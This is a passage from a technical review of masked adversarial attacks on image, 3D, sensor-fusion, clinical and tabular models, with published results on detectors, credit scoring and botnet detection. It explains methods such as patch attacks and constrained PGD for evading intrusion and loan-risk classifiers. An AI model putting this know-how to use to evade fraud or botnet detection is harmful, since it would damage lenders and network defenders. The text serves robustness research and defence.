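The simplest region is a rectangle. In object detection, a model has to draw a labelled box around each object in an image, so the datasets already include boxes. But a box around a bicycle also contains the road visible through its frame, so an attack confined to the box changes some background too.

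Segmentation gives a tighter mask because it assigns every pixel to an object or to the background. *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack* (Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen, 2024) used the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline objects. *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) used existing outlines for one dataset and, for two others, a network that predicts where people look in an image. A pixel counted as foreground if the network's score for it was above the midpoint between the image's lowest and highest scores. The background mask is one minus the foreground mask.

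An inaccurate mask can weaken the test. Zeybey and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of eight kinds of object. Accuracy fell to zero for seven of them but only to 12.2% for the couch, probably because the mask covered just one of the two couches. Resizing can also make a mask inaccurate, because ordinary interpolation leaves fractional values along the edge. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps every value at 0 or 1.

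### Small changes and patches

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 1 removes the limit on the size of the changes and turns a masked test into a patch attack. The attack can then replace the region with any picture p:

x + δ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

When Arvinte and colleagues removed the limit ε, masked PGD succeeded far more often but was also much easier to detect. Their detector subtracts a denoised copy of the image from the original and examines the difference. When set to catch 95% of attacked images, it raised false alarms on 25.75% of unattacked images with ε at 8/255, and on 0.00% with no limit on the patches. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

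The patch's position also matters. Arvinte and colleagues ran another attack, a Carlini and Wagner attack that did try to avoid the detector. It used 6-by-6-pixel patches with no limit on pixel values and targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. It succeeded on 32.05% of attempts on average, but for 87.8% of the images, at least one of the 40 positions they tried worked. Testing one random position can therefore greatly overstate robustness to a patch in the best position, which the placement searches in the previous section try to find.

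A patch made for one photograph may fail on another, and a printed sticker has to work from many distances and angles. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues therefore optimised a single pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations. Each step raised the target label's average score over a random sample of these combinations. Their printed round sticker made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. LaVAN, a 2018 attack by Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, could change the label with a patch that covered about 2% of the image and none of the main object.

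### How the background affects an object's label

Changes outside an object can alter its label because a network combines information from different parts of the image. A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can affect the unit's value. After four layers of 3-by-3 convolutions, the receptive field is 9 pixels wide. A 2-by-2 pooling step after the second layer widens it to 14, and in a deep network it can cover most of the image. A detector that classifies only the features inside a box therefore still uses features computed partly from pixels outside it. In a vision transformer, attention can link any two parts of the image in the first layer.

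Many classifiers also average their final features over all positions. Suppose the final grid has 49 positions and the object covers 20 of them. Each object position gives the correct label a lead of 2 over a rival label, and each background position gives it no lead. The total lead is 40, and the average is 40/49, or about 0.82. If an attack on the background changes the lead at each of the 29 background positions to −1.5, the total becomes 40 − 43.5 = −3.5, and the prediction flips even though the features at the object's positions haven't changed.

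Some of this influence is useful. Water is evidence for a boat, for example, and some defences use such relationships to catch attacks. One of them, SCEME, checks whether each detected object's context is typical for its label and raises an alarm if it isn't. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attack can evade this check by changing the context too. In one image, the attack made the detector label a car as a bicycle and report a person overlapping it.

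### Attacks on the object alone

Yin and colleagues also measured how much less often the attack succeeds when it may change only the target's bounding box. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Each attack tried to give an object a chosen wrong category, hide it, or make an object appear where there was only background. For the last goal, the restricted attack could change only the patch of background where the object should appear. The L∞ budget was 10/255. The fooling rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, whether or not SCEME raises an alarm.

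| Goal | VOC, whole image | VOC, target region only | COCO, whole image | COCO, target region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | 88.63% | 66.74% | 86.90% | 67.22% |
| Hiding | 98.57% | 88.63% | 90.82% | 90.82% |
| False appearance | 68.20% | 34.54% | 66.36% | 43.14% |

The attack keeps most of its power when it changes only the target region, at least for hiding an object or giving it the wrong category. Hiding depends least on changing the surroundings, which makes sense because a missing object rarely looks out of place, while a false one often does. The fooling rate for creating false objects on VOC halves when the attack can't change the surroundings.

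The attack also had to satisfy the context check, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the region. A simpler whole-image attack that ignored the check gave objects a chosen wrong category 97.02% of the time on VOC, compared with 88.63% for the full attack. Yin and colleagues didn't run the simpler attack on the target region alone, so freezing the surroundings may have weakened the attack mainly by making the context check harder to satisfy. A fair comparison would also have to control for the target region having fewer free elements than the whole image.

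When hiding objects in COCO, 68.6% of attacks both fool the model and pass the check if they can change the whole image, compared with 73.5% if they can change only the target region. These figures are the fooling rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that pass the check. As explained earlier, a perfect attack would do at least as well when it can change the whole image, so this attack misses some of the best perturbations.

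### Attacks on the background alone

In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) reversed the mask, keeping the objects in each COCO image intact and replacing the rest with a pattern meant to stop the detector from finding anything. The pattern could take any valid pixel values and had to work for every image, so this is a universal patch attack with the objects cut out of the patch. They optimised the pattern with a variant of Adam, a common training algorithm, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels to make the pattern easier to display in the real world.

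They tested 19 detectors and scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. They also replaced the background with random noise as a comparison, because pasting an object onto any strange background might confuse a detector.

| Detector | Clean image | Random-noise background | Optimised background |
|---|---|---|---|
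| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.360 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.595 | 0.503 | 0.392 |
| TOOD | 0.619 | 0.530 | 0.463 |

For YOLOv5x, noise accounts for less than a quarter of the total drop, so the optimised pattern caused most of it. For TOOD, noise accounts for more than half. Lian and colleagues conclude that patterns transfer well between detectors, but the transfer is less impressive when compared with noise. Patterns optimised on the other 18 detectors lowered YOLOv5x's score to between 0.479 and 0.565, and noise alone lowered it to 0.593.

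Objects surrounded by other objects, such as a phone in front of people or passengers inside a bus, were the hardest to hide. The mask keeps the pattern off every object, so these objects may have little or no pattern near them. The experiment did not test small background changes, because it did not limit the perturbation to a small ε. It models someone who controls the whole scene behind an object. In a physical version, Lian and colleagues filmed a bottle in front of an LED screen that displayed the pattern.

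### Separate budgets for foreground and background

Tong and colleagues let the attack change both the foreground and the background but gave the background a larger budget, arguing that people pay less attention to it. An optional term in the attack's objective discourages changes that would draw attention to the background. At each PGD step, the attack updates the two parts of the perturbation separately, projects each onto its own budget, and adds them together. Because the masks don't overlap, projecting the parts separately gives the nearest allowed perturbation for the whole image, if we ignore the limit on valid pixel values.

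The main test used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images 224 pixels wide and high. The L2 budgets were 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. If the background fills 45% of the image and the attack spreads its changes evenly within each region, each background element can change by about 20/255 and each foreground element by less than 2/255. A ResNet34 trained on PGD examples with an L2 budget of 2 was less than 10% accurate under this attack. Training on examples with the two separate budgets raised accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

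The result shows only that robustness to small changes across the whole image doesn't extend to large changes behind the object. The combined perturbation can be ten times as long as any in the first model's training. The result doesn't establish that the background is especially vulnerable, because Tong and colleagues didn't test equally large changes to the foreground. They sensibly left these out, since a large foreground change can make the object hard for people to recognise, and the original label may then no longer be right. The test set had only 100 images, so each one accounts for one percentage point.

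### Removing the background

In *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) tested whether removing the background from images makes a classifier more robust. They blacked out the background in training and testing and let PGD change only the foreground, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. (They use "attention mask" to mean this blacking out, not the transformer mechanism.) The comparison model received whole images, and the attack on it could change every pixel.

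With ordinary training, removing the background hardly helped on small images cut from COCO, where accuracy under attack rose from 2.28% to 3.01%. On German traffic signs, it rose from 18.69% to 38.38%. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack rose from 30.80% to 53.62% on COCO and from 55.25% to 64.57% on traffic signs.

The masked attacks described so far leave the background visible but unchanged, whereas here the model was retrained on images with the background blacked out. Part of the gain may also come from having fewer inputs, since about 56% of the COCO pixels and 25% of the traffic-sign pixels remained. Vaishnavi and colleagues point to earlier theory in which robustness falls in proportion to 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows. By that rule, the smallest perturbation that fools the model would be about 1.3 times as large on COCO and twice as large on traffic signs, regardless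 of which pixels were removed. The blacked-out background may also have helped by giving the model a clean outline of the object that the attack couldn't alter. In real use, a segmentation network would have to find that outline, and an attacker could target that network instead.

### From photographs to 3D scenes

Zeybey and colleagues tested whether changes to an object in photographs survive when software turns the photographs into a 3D scene. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs. For each of eight objects, they attacked 41 photographs with an iterated, masked FGSM, built a scene from 35 of them and rendered it from all 41 camera positions.

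| Images given to CLIP | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.9% | 2.1% |
| Renders from the 35 camera positions used to build the scene | 95.4% | 12.5% |
| Renders from the other 6 positions | 91.2% | 35.4% |

The attack still works after reconstruction but is weaker from new angles. For a fire hydrant, CLIP's accuracy was 8.5% from the positions used to build the scene and 83.3% from new positions, although there were only six new views per object.

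Zeybey and colleagues argue that restricting changes to the object makes the attack more effective and avoids artefacts in the reconstructed background. They didn't run the same attack on whole images, so the experiment can't show whether the mask helped. Their ε is the size of each step, and they don't project the update, so only the valid pixel range and the stopping rule limit the total change. This makes the results hard to compare with PGD results elsewhere that use a fixed budget.

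Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, used PGD to change the Gaussian blobs that make up a 3D scene, without access to the photographs used to build it, and fooled detectors including Faster R-CNN. They also hid textures visible only from certain angles in a model of a car, so that the detector identified the car as a suitcase from above and a stop sign from behind.

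### One sensor in a fusion model

A fusion model combines several input streams, such as a camera image and the distances measured by LiDAR, a laser scanner. Engineers often hope that if one sensor fails, the others will keep the prediction correct. A tester can check this by letting the attack change every element of one stream while keeping the others fixed.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports this test on models with three streams. One model detected cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI, a driving dataset, from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. Each attack changed one stream, using ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 16/256. The table gives average precision for cars, this time on a scale of 0 to 100.

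| How the model combines the streams | No attack | Camera attacked | LiDAR depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the features | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averages the features | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Learned gates, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' robust fusion | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model without the attacked stream | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

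The two standard models predicted poorly when one sensor was attacked, even though the untouched sensors contained enough information for a good prediction. A model trained on only the two depth maps scored 90.4, but adding an attacked camera image to the same depth maps lowered the score to 14.3.

Averaging fails because one stream can outweigh the others. Suppose the correct label leads by 4 in each of three streams. If an attack changes the lead in one stream to −10, the average lead is (4 + 4 − 10)/3, or about −0.67, and the prediction is wrong. A majority vote would still be right, because the correct label leads in the other two streams.

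The robust version adds a small network that compares the streams and estimates which one, if any, disagrees with the others. It also combines the features in four ways, one using all three streams and three that each leave one out, and weights each combination according to the small network's estimates. Yang and colleagues trained these parts on PGD examples and left the networks that process each stream unchanged.

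The defence works less well when the streams have less information in common. When the task was to recognise kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound, attacking any one stream reduced the standard model's accuracy on full actions from 30.2% to 0.0%. With robust fusion, accuracy was 16.8% when the attack changed the video frames and 22.1% when it changed the motion or the sound. The comparison network identified attacked video frames 73.4% of the time, versus 93.5% for attacked camera images in the driving model.

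The PGD attack had full access to the defence, which makes the test more credible, but it ran for only ten steps, and a stronger attack might lower the robust scores. The driving test is also less physically realistic than it looks, because the mask lets the attack change only the image or only the stereo depth map. The depth map comes from cameras, so someone who alters what the cameras see may change both.

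*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacks only the camera input of 3D detection models that combine camera and LiDAR, to test whether the camera is the less important sensor, given that LiDAR measures distance directly. For models that are most sensitive around the object itself, the attack attaches a patch to the target. In the paper's example, the detector misses a patched vehicle.

The masked stream can also come from another vehicle. Some proposed systems let cars see around obstacles by exchanging feature maps, the intermediate outputs of their detectors. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, confined PGD to a small square of one simulated car's shared map. With no defence in place, the attack created a false object in 94.3% of attempts and removed a real one in 96.8%.

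### Video frames and clinical measurements

For a video, the input array has an extra dimension for time, and a mask can allow changes to every pixel in a few frames and none in the others. The effect of changing one frame depends on how the model combines them. If it averages the scores of 16 frames, each frame has a sixteenth of the weight, although an extreme score can still dominate, as in the fusion example. A recurrent network carries a summary forward from frame to frame. If it halves the old summary and adds the new frame's value at each step, then after five frames a change of 0.2 in the last frame shifts the result by 0.2, while the same change in the first frame shifts it by only 0.0125. Testers should therefore try frames at different times before they conclude that a model can tolerate one altered frame.

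Attacking isolated frames can also make an attack detectable. Yin and colleagues describe a defence by Jia and colleagues that checks for frames whose predicted labels differ from those of neighbouring frames. Such frames are more common in attacked videos than in ordinary ones.

A hospital record can have a similar layout, with a row for each hour and a column for each measurement. Letting the attack change only one column tests errors in a single kind of measurement, and letting it change only one cell tests an error in a single reading. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models* (2018), Sun and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that makes predictions from such records. They were mainly interested in recording errors, not malicious hackers, and wanted to find the measurements where an error would do the most harm so that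 staff could check them more carefully.

Missing values complicate these masks. If nobody measures a patient's potassium for six hours, the software may fill the gap by repeating the last reading. An error in that reading would then appear in several cells, and a mask that lets the attack change only one of them would understate the error's effect. The mask has to let the attack change all these cells by the same amount.

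### Turning a region limit into a guarantee

Certified patch defences prove that no patch up to a given size can change a particular prediction, whereas a failed attack can't show this. They rely on the patch covering only a small part of the image.

One method, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, classifies an image many times from narrow strips and takes a vote. If the image is 32 pixels wide and each strip is 4 pixels wide, there are 32 strips, including those that run off the right edge and continue at the left. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so it can change at most 8 votes, whatever its colours or position. If the correct label wins by 25 votes to 7, the worst patch leaves it ahead by 17 to 15, and the prediction is certified. A result of 24 to 8 is not certified because a patch could turn it into a tie.

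PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, blanks out parts of the image to remove an adversarial patch. It tries enough positions that at least one blank area must cover the whole patch. It certifies a prediction if the classifier gives the right label with every pair of these areas blanked out. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of test images against any square patch covering 2% of the image, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images.

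These percentages are lower bounds on robust accuracy under the stated patch limit, whereas a masked attack gives an upper bound. Gradient masking can't inflate the guarantee because computing it doesn't use gradients. The strip method takes extra computation because it runs the classifier 32 times per image.

The guarantee also applies only within the stated limit. Two separate patches, each 5 pixels wide, could touch 16 of the 32 strips. Even a unanimous vote could then become a tie, so the strip method in this example couldn't certify any image against both patches.

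## Attacks on tabular data with features that cannot change

Attacks on tabular data often need a mask because some columns cannot change, such as the loan applicant's date of birth mentioned earlier. Similarly, in network traffic, someone who runs a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can slow a connection down or pad it with extra data, but may have to keep the protocol that the bots use.

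Which columns are immutable depends on the attacker. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, froze 19 columns of a credit-scoring dataset because the lender, not the borrower, controls them. A dishonest employee of the lender would need a different mask. Protected characteristics such as sex or race are usually frozen, though letting the attack change only one of them can serve as a fairness test.

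Some features can change in only one direction. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used, an attacker may add connections but not remove them. A mask of zeros and ones can't express this limit, so the tester has to let the column change and set its lower limit to the original value.

### One botnet feature at a time

Yumlembam and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could hide botnet traffic by changing one column. Their detectors classified network flows (records of single connections) using nine columns, including duration, data rate and byte counts. The flows came from ISCX and ISOT, two public collections of botnet and ordinary traffic.

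To attack duration, they used a mask with a 1 for duration and a 0 for the other eight columns, and multiplied the gradient by this mask at every step. They used a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to fool the model. The attack first changed the free column at random by up to 10%, then ran for up to 2,000 iterations, keeping the column within the range found in the data.

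The gradients came from a neural network. This table gives the approximate share of botnet flows that the network missed by the end of the attack.

| Free column | ISCX | ISOT |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Source window size | 60% | 15% |
| Hops from the source | 9.5% | 99% |
| Bytes from the source | 20% | 22% |
| Bytes from the destination | 20% | 79.5% |
| Total bytes | 17.5% | 88% |

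Changing duration had almost no effect, with 14.1% of flows missed on ISOT. Changing either of the two time-to-live columns, which record how many more routers a packet may pass through, hid every botnet flow on ISCX.

The altered flows worked less well on other models. A decision tree, the most accurate detector on ISCX, missed only 3.4% of botnet flows without an attack. It missed about 50% after the attack changed a time-to-live column, but only around 4% after the attack changed total bytes or the data rate.

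Duration is probably less safe than it looks. Yumlembam and colleagues also used a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce false records that another can't distinguish from real ones. On ISOT, its early changes to duration made the neural network detector miss about 80% of botnet flows. By the end of training, both the changes and their effect had shrunk to almost nothing.

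The Carlini and Wagner results may be too low for other columns as well. On ISOT, the share of flows the detector missed when the attack changed window size fell from 32.5% to about 15% as the attack ran longer, which can't happen if an attack keeps its best result. The paper's printed penalty formula is also reversed and would reward the attack for being detected, although the pseudocode is correct.

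The results for hops have a different problem. After each attack, Yumlembam and colleagues recalculated the columns that depend on the changed column. They set the time to live to its initial value minus the number of hops, and give 255 as an example of an initial value. But many computers start at 64 or 128. The average distance between original and altered flows was 191.0 to 191.6 on ISCX and about 127.1 on ISOT, almost exactly 255 − 64 and 255 − 128.

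So the recalculation alone seems to have changed the time to live by 191 or 127 in a typical flow, no matter how little the attack changed the hops. The 99% on ISOT may be mostly due to this change. The same formula could explain the results for time to live, since it would turn a flow with 4 hops and a time to live of 60 into one with 195 hops. A simple control is to recalculate the columns of unaltered flows and count how many the detector then misses.

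After retraining, the decision tree missed only 121 of 1,946,863 altered flows. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the tree had trained on those same flows and Yumlembam and colleagues didn't attack the retrained model.

### A loan row that cannot exist

As noted earlier, a mask can't keep related columns consistent. Consider a loan with equal monthly payments. If the amount is A, the monthly interest rate is r and the term is n months, the payment is

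P = A · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Suppose an attack may change the amount and lowers it from 12,000 to 10,000 euros.

| Row | Amount | Term | Yearly interest | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,000 | 36 months | 12% | 398.57 |
| Amount free, payment frozen | 10,000 | 36 months | 12% | 398.57 |
| Amount free, payment recalculated | 10,000 | 36 months | 12% | 332.14 |

The second row is impossible because a payment of 398.57 on a three-year loan of 10,000 euros would mean interest of about 25% a year, but the row gives 12%. No applicant could make use of a model error on this row. Letting the attack change the payment too doesn't help, because it would change the two columns independently. Freezing both gives valid rows but leaves the amount untested.

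Recalculating the payment after the attack, as in the botnet study, gives a valid row but can undo the attack. Suppose the model computes a risk score that falls by 0.02 for every 1,000 euros added to the amount and rises by 0.002 for every euro added to the payment. With the payment frozen, an attack meant to lower the score will raise the amount. But each extra 1,000 euros adds 33.21 euros to the recalculated payment, which raises the score by 0.066. Overall, the score rises by about 0.046, so the attack should have lowered the amount.

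The gradient has to include both effects:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂P) · (∂P/∂A)

The tester can get this from backpropagation by having the wrapper described earlier compute the payment from the amount. The wrapper then inserts both values into the stored copy of the input and calls the real model. FGSM and PGD work as usual, with the amount as the only free element.

Calculating a dependent column requires a formula. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, give body mass index as an easy case, since it follows exactly from height and weight. For columns with a looser relationship, they fit regression models that predict the dependent column from the columns that influence it.

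The method cannot handle circular dependencies between features. In the botnet data, duration and data rate can each be calculated from the other and the total bytes, so the tester has to choose which one to recalculate. A regression also predicts a typical value, so an attack that allows only that value will miss errors on unusual but genuine records.

### Whole numbers, categories and ranges

Gradient attacks produce fractions, but many columns hold only whole numbers. Suppose an applicant has had two earlier loans and the budget for that column is 0.6. PGD may move the value to 2.6. Rounding up to 3 breaks the budget and rounding down to 2 undoes the change, so the column is in effect frozen. With a larger budget, the rounded value can differ from the original, but the tester has to run the model again on the rounded row because the prediction may change back.

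Categorical features are harder to handle. Most models require numeric inputs, so categories are usually one-hot encoded: each category gets its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the three columns stand for renting, owning a home and living with family, a person who rents might be (1, 0, 0). An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can turn this into (0.7, 0.3, 0), which does not represent any of the three categories. Switching fully to another category is a change of size 1 under L∞ and √2 (about 1.41) under L2. The mask has to free or freeze all three columns together, since freeing only one could produce a row with two categories or none.

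One-hot encoding can also make an attack look as if it respects immutable features. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often several attacks, run without masks, changed features such as sex and race. One test used a small neural network and Adult, a standard dataset of census records for predicting income. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary and has no perturbation budget, changed race in 648 of 6,513 records, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. FGSM and PGD changed none of these features in any record.

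He and colleagues warn that the zeros are not evidence of compliance and attribute them to the one-hot encoding. The budget also matters. They ran FGSM and PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3, so a 1 could fall only to 0.7 and a 0 could rise only to 0.3. The software converts the row back by taking the largest value, so it always recovers the original category. With a budget above 0.5, the count might no longer be zero.

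The count also covered only categories. He and colleagues themselves name age as an example of an immutable feature, but age is a number in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. FGSM changed an average of 3.93 features per COMPAS record when attacking logistic regression. If it changed no categories, these must all be among the dataset's four numerical features, so it changed age in at least 93% of the records. (For a third dataset, on German credit, the paper prints exactly the same counts as for COMPAS, which looks like a copying error.)

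An attack can ignore the relations between features as well as the fact that some features cannot change. In one COMPAS record, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age group as "Greater than 45". It also changed his race.

Range limits are easier to enforce, by clipping, but they don't ensure that a row is plausible. In a diabetes dataset, an attack called LowProFool raised one patient's body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1 and another's from 29.7 to 67.1. It raised both patients' glucose readings to 199. The attack seems to have reached the upper limits of these columns, since it stopped at the same values for both patients. Some patient in the data may well have had an index of 67.1, but these two could hardly reach it while their skin folds thickened by less than 5 millimetres.

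### Adding the relations to PGD

Constrained PGD (CPGD), which Simonetto and other colleagues introduced in 2021, handles relations by adding penalties to the loss. It tries to maximise

L(x + δ, y) − the sum of the penalties for broken rules

Each penalty is zero when the row satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For example, the host name in a web address can't be longer than the whole address, so the penalty can be max(0, h − u), where h is the length of the host name and u is the length of the address. If an attack makes the host name 22 characters long and the address 20, the penalty is 2, and its gradient steers the attack toward a shorter host name or a longer address.

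Penalties work even when no column can be calculated exactly from the others, but reducing them can conflict with fooling the model. In the impossible loan row, the payment is wrong by 66.43 euros. If the penalty uses that number unscaled, it is far larger than a cross-entropy loss of 1 or 2, and the attack will do little except correct the payment. If the penalty is too small, the attack fools the model with an invalid row. Scaling the columns helps, but Simonetto and colleagues report that CPGD has difficulty fooling the model while keeping the row valid.

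CPGD's step sizes may matter even more. It starts with a step of ε/10 and divides the step by ten at set points in the run. Simonetto and colleagues ran it for only ten iterations, and with so few, their formula divides the step after every iteration. The steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on, which add up to about 0.11ε, so CPGD can use only about a ninth of its budget unless the gradients are large enough to lengthen the steps.

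Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) keeps the penalties and makes four changes:

- The step size starts at 2ε and adapts as in Auto-PGD, with the first check at the third of the ten iterations.
- The updates have momentum, also as in Auto-PGD.
- The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
- After every step, a repair recalculates any column that has to equal a formula.

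In the loan example, the repair replaces 398.57 with 332.14 as soon as the amount reaches 10,000, so the next gradient is computed on a valid row. The same repair can keep an immutable column fixed by using its original value as the formula.

CAPGD repairs each row after projecting it onto the ε budget, so the repair can take the row outside the budget again. A row therefore counts as a success only if a final check shows that it satisfies every rule, stays within ε and changes the prediction.

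### Results on four datasets

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on four datasets, each with its own rules.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Columns | Relations between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Predict unpaid loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10, of which 7 non-linear |
| WiDS | Predict deaths in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |
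| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 rules, including the ban on removing connections |

They trained five kinds of neural network on each dataset and attacked them with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only correctly classified rows from the class that an attacker would want to hide, such as phishing addresses or unpaid loans. The scores are therefore the share of that class that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An attack that produces an invalid row counts as failed.

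The next table gives the results for one of the five networks, RLN, which learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight. MOEVA searches without using gradients, and CAA combines MOEVA with CAPGD.

| Dataset | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 94.4% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| LCLD | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
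| WiDS | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% |
| CTU | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

The credit model looked perfectly robust under the two older gradient attacks, LowProFool and CPGD. Under CAPGD, with the same budget and rules, the model identified almost none of the unpaid loans. Across all datasets and networks, CAPGD succeeded on every row where either older attack had succeeded, and on 6,597 rows where both had failed.

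The networks differed greatly. STG, which learns which columns to use, still identified 72.6% of phishing addresses and 55.5% of unpaid loans under CAPGD.

Simonetto and colleagues also tested CAPGD with parts removed one at a time. On the phishing data, RLN's accuracy under attack was 30.2% without the adaptive steps, compared with 12.6% for the full version. Removing the repair step made a difference only on the credit data, where it raised the accuracy of one network, TabNet, from 6.3% to 30.4%. This is probably because the repair changes only columns with an exact formula. The rules for web addresses are mostly inequalities and conditions, which don't give an exact value to calculate. For example, an address containing "http" must also contain a slash.

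Training on PGD examples helped some models. RLN then identified 63.0% of unpaid loans under CAA, up from 0.0%. After the same training, TabNet identified none even without an attack, presumably because it had learned to predict that every borrower would repay. These scores should be reported with the false-alarm rate, because a model that flagged every loan would identify 100% of the unpaid ones under any attack.

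### When gradients find nothing

None of the three gradient attacks fooled any of the five networks on the botnet data, but the search-based attack showed that not all five were robust.

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered copies of a row, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and selects the best for the next round. It searches for copies that lower the model's probability for the correct class, keep the change small and reduce violations of the rules. Because it needs only the model's output, it also works on decision trees and random forests.

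After 100 rounds, TabNet's score on the botnet data had fallen from 96.1% to 0.0%. VIME, a network that first learns to fill in missing values, had fallen from 95.1% to 40.8%, and RLN only from 97.8% to 94.0%. But RLN and VIME both dropped below 40% with 200 rounds and reached zero with 1,000. The other two networks, STG and TabTransformer, stayed at 95.3% throughout. They may be robust to changes within the rules, or the search may have missed changes that would lower their scores.

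On the botnet data, raising the number of gradient iterations made no difference, and raising ε made little difference. The large number of rules probably limited the attack, since breaking any one of them invalidates a row. The results don't separate rows that failed to fool the model from rows that fooled it but broke a rule. If most rows are invalid, the tester should work on the repair, but if they are valid and don't fool the model, the gradients are more likely the problem.

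Ordinary PGD did far more damage in the 2026 intrusion-detection tests by Raj and colleagues described earlier, where it could change every feature. Those tests used different data and models, so the comparison can't show how much the rules protect a detector. But PGD that can change every feature can produce traffic records that no real connection would generate, and it may lower accuracy far more than a real intruder could.

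CAA saves time by running CAPGD first, then running MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails. Against the RLN network on the phishing data, CAPGD took about 1 second, MOEVA 74 seconds and CAA 19 seconds. CAA gave the lowest score, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. In the remaining combination, another search method scored 0.6 points lower.

### Tabular foundation models

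A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. For a new task, the user supplies labelled rows as context along with the row to classify, and the model predicts the label without further training.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tests CAPGD and CAA against two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker could read the model's weights and the context but could change only the row to classify. The budget was again 0.5. The tests covered the phishing, credit and intensive-care data but not the botnet data, whose 756 columns exceed the models' limit of 500.

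Under the CAA attack on the credit data, TabPFNv2 detected 8.5% of unpaid loans and TabICL detected 10.2%. STG, the most robust of the specialised models, detected 52.6%. So training on many artificial tables did not protect TabPFNv2 and TabICL against small, valid changes to a loan application.

Foundation models can also help an attacker who can't see the target model. Since a foundation model needs only some labelled rows, the attacker can set one up quickly, attack it with gradients, and send the altered rows to the real target. Djilani and colleagues found that such rows fooled random forests and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The rows also fooled neural networks designed for tables, but to a lesser extent.

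Djilani and colleagues defended the model in a new way, by gradually replacing the context rows with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. They left the weights unchanged. On the credit data, this raised the score under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, and it worked better than retraining the weights on attacked rows.

An adversarially trained STG scored 81.5% on the same data. That is higher than the 66.4% an ordinary STG scored without any attack in the earlier tests by Simonetto and colleagues. The adversarially trained model may therefore catch more unpaid loans partly by flagging more applicants of every kind.

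## Measuring which features a prediction depends on

A masked attack with a fixed budget either succeeds or fails on each input. The smallest budget at which it succeeds is a finer measurement that a tester can compare across masks. Hsieh and colleagues use this budget to judge explanations, which are lists of the features that supposedly led a model to its prediction.

### Free the features, then freeze them

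Let S be a set of features and y the label that the model predicts for x. Robustness-S is the size of the smallest δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

where f gives the predicted label. Since y is the model's own prediction, the definition also works on inputs that the model misclassifies. Inverting the mask gives Robustness-S̄, where S̄ contains every feature outside S.

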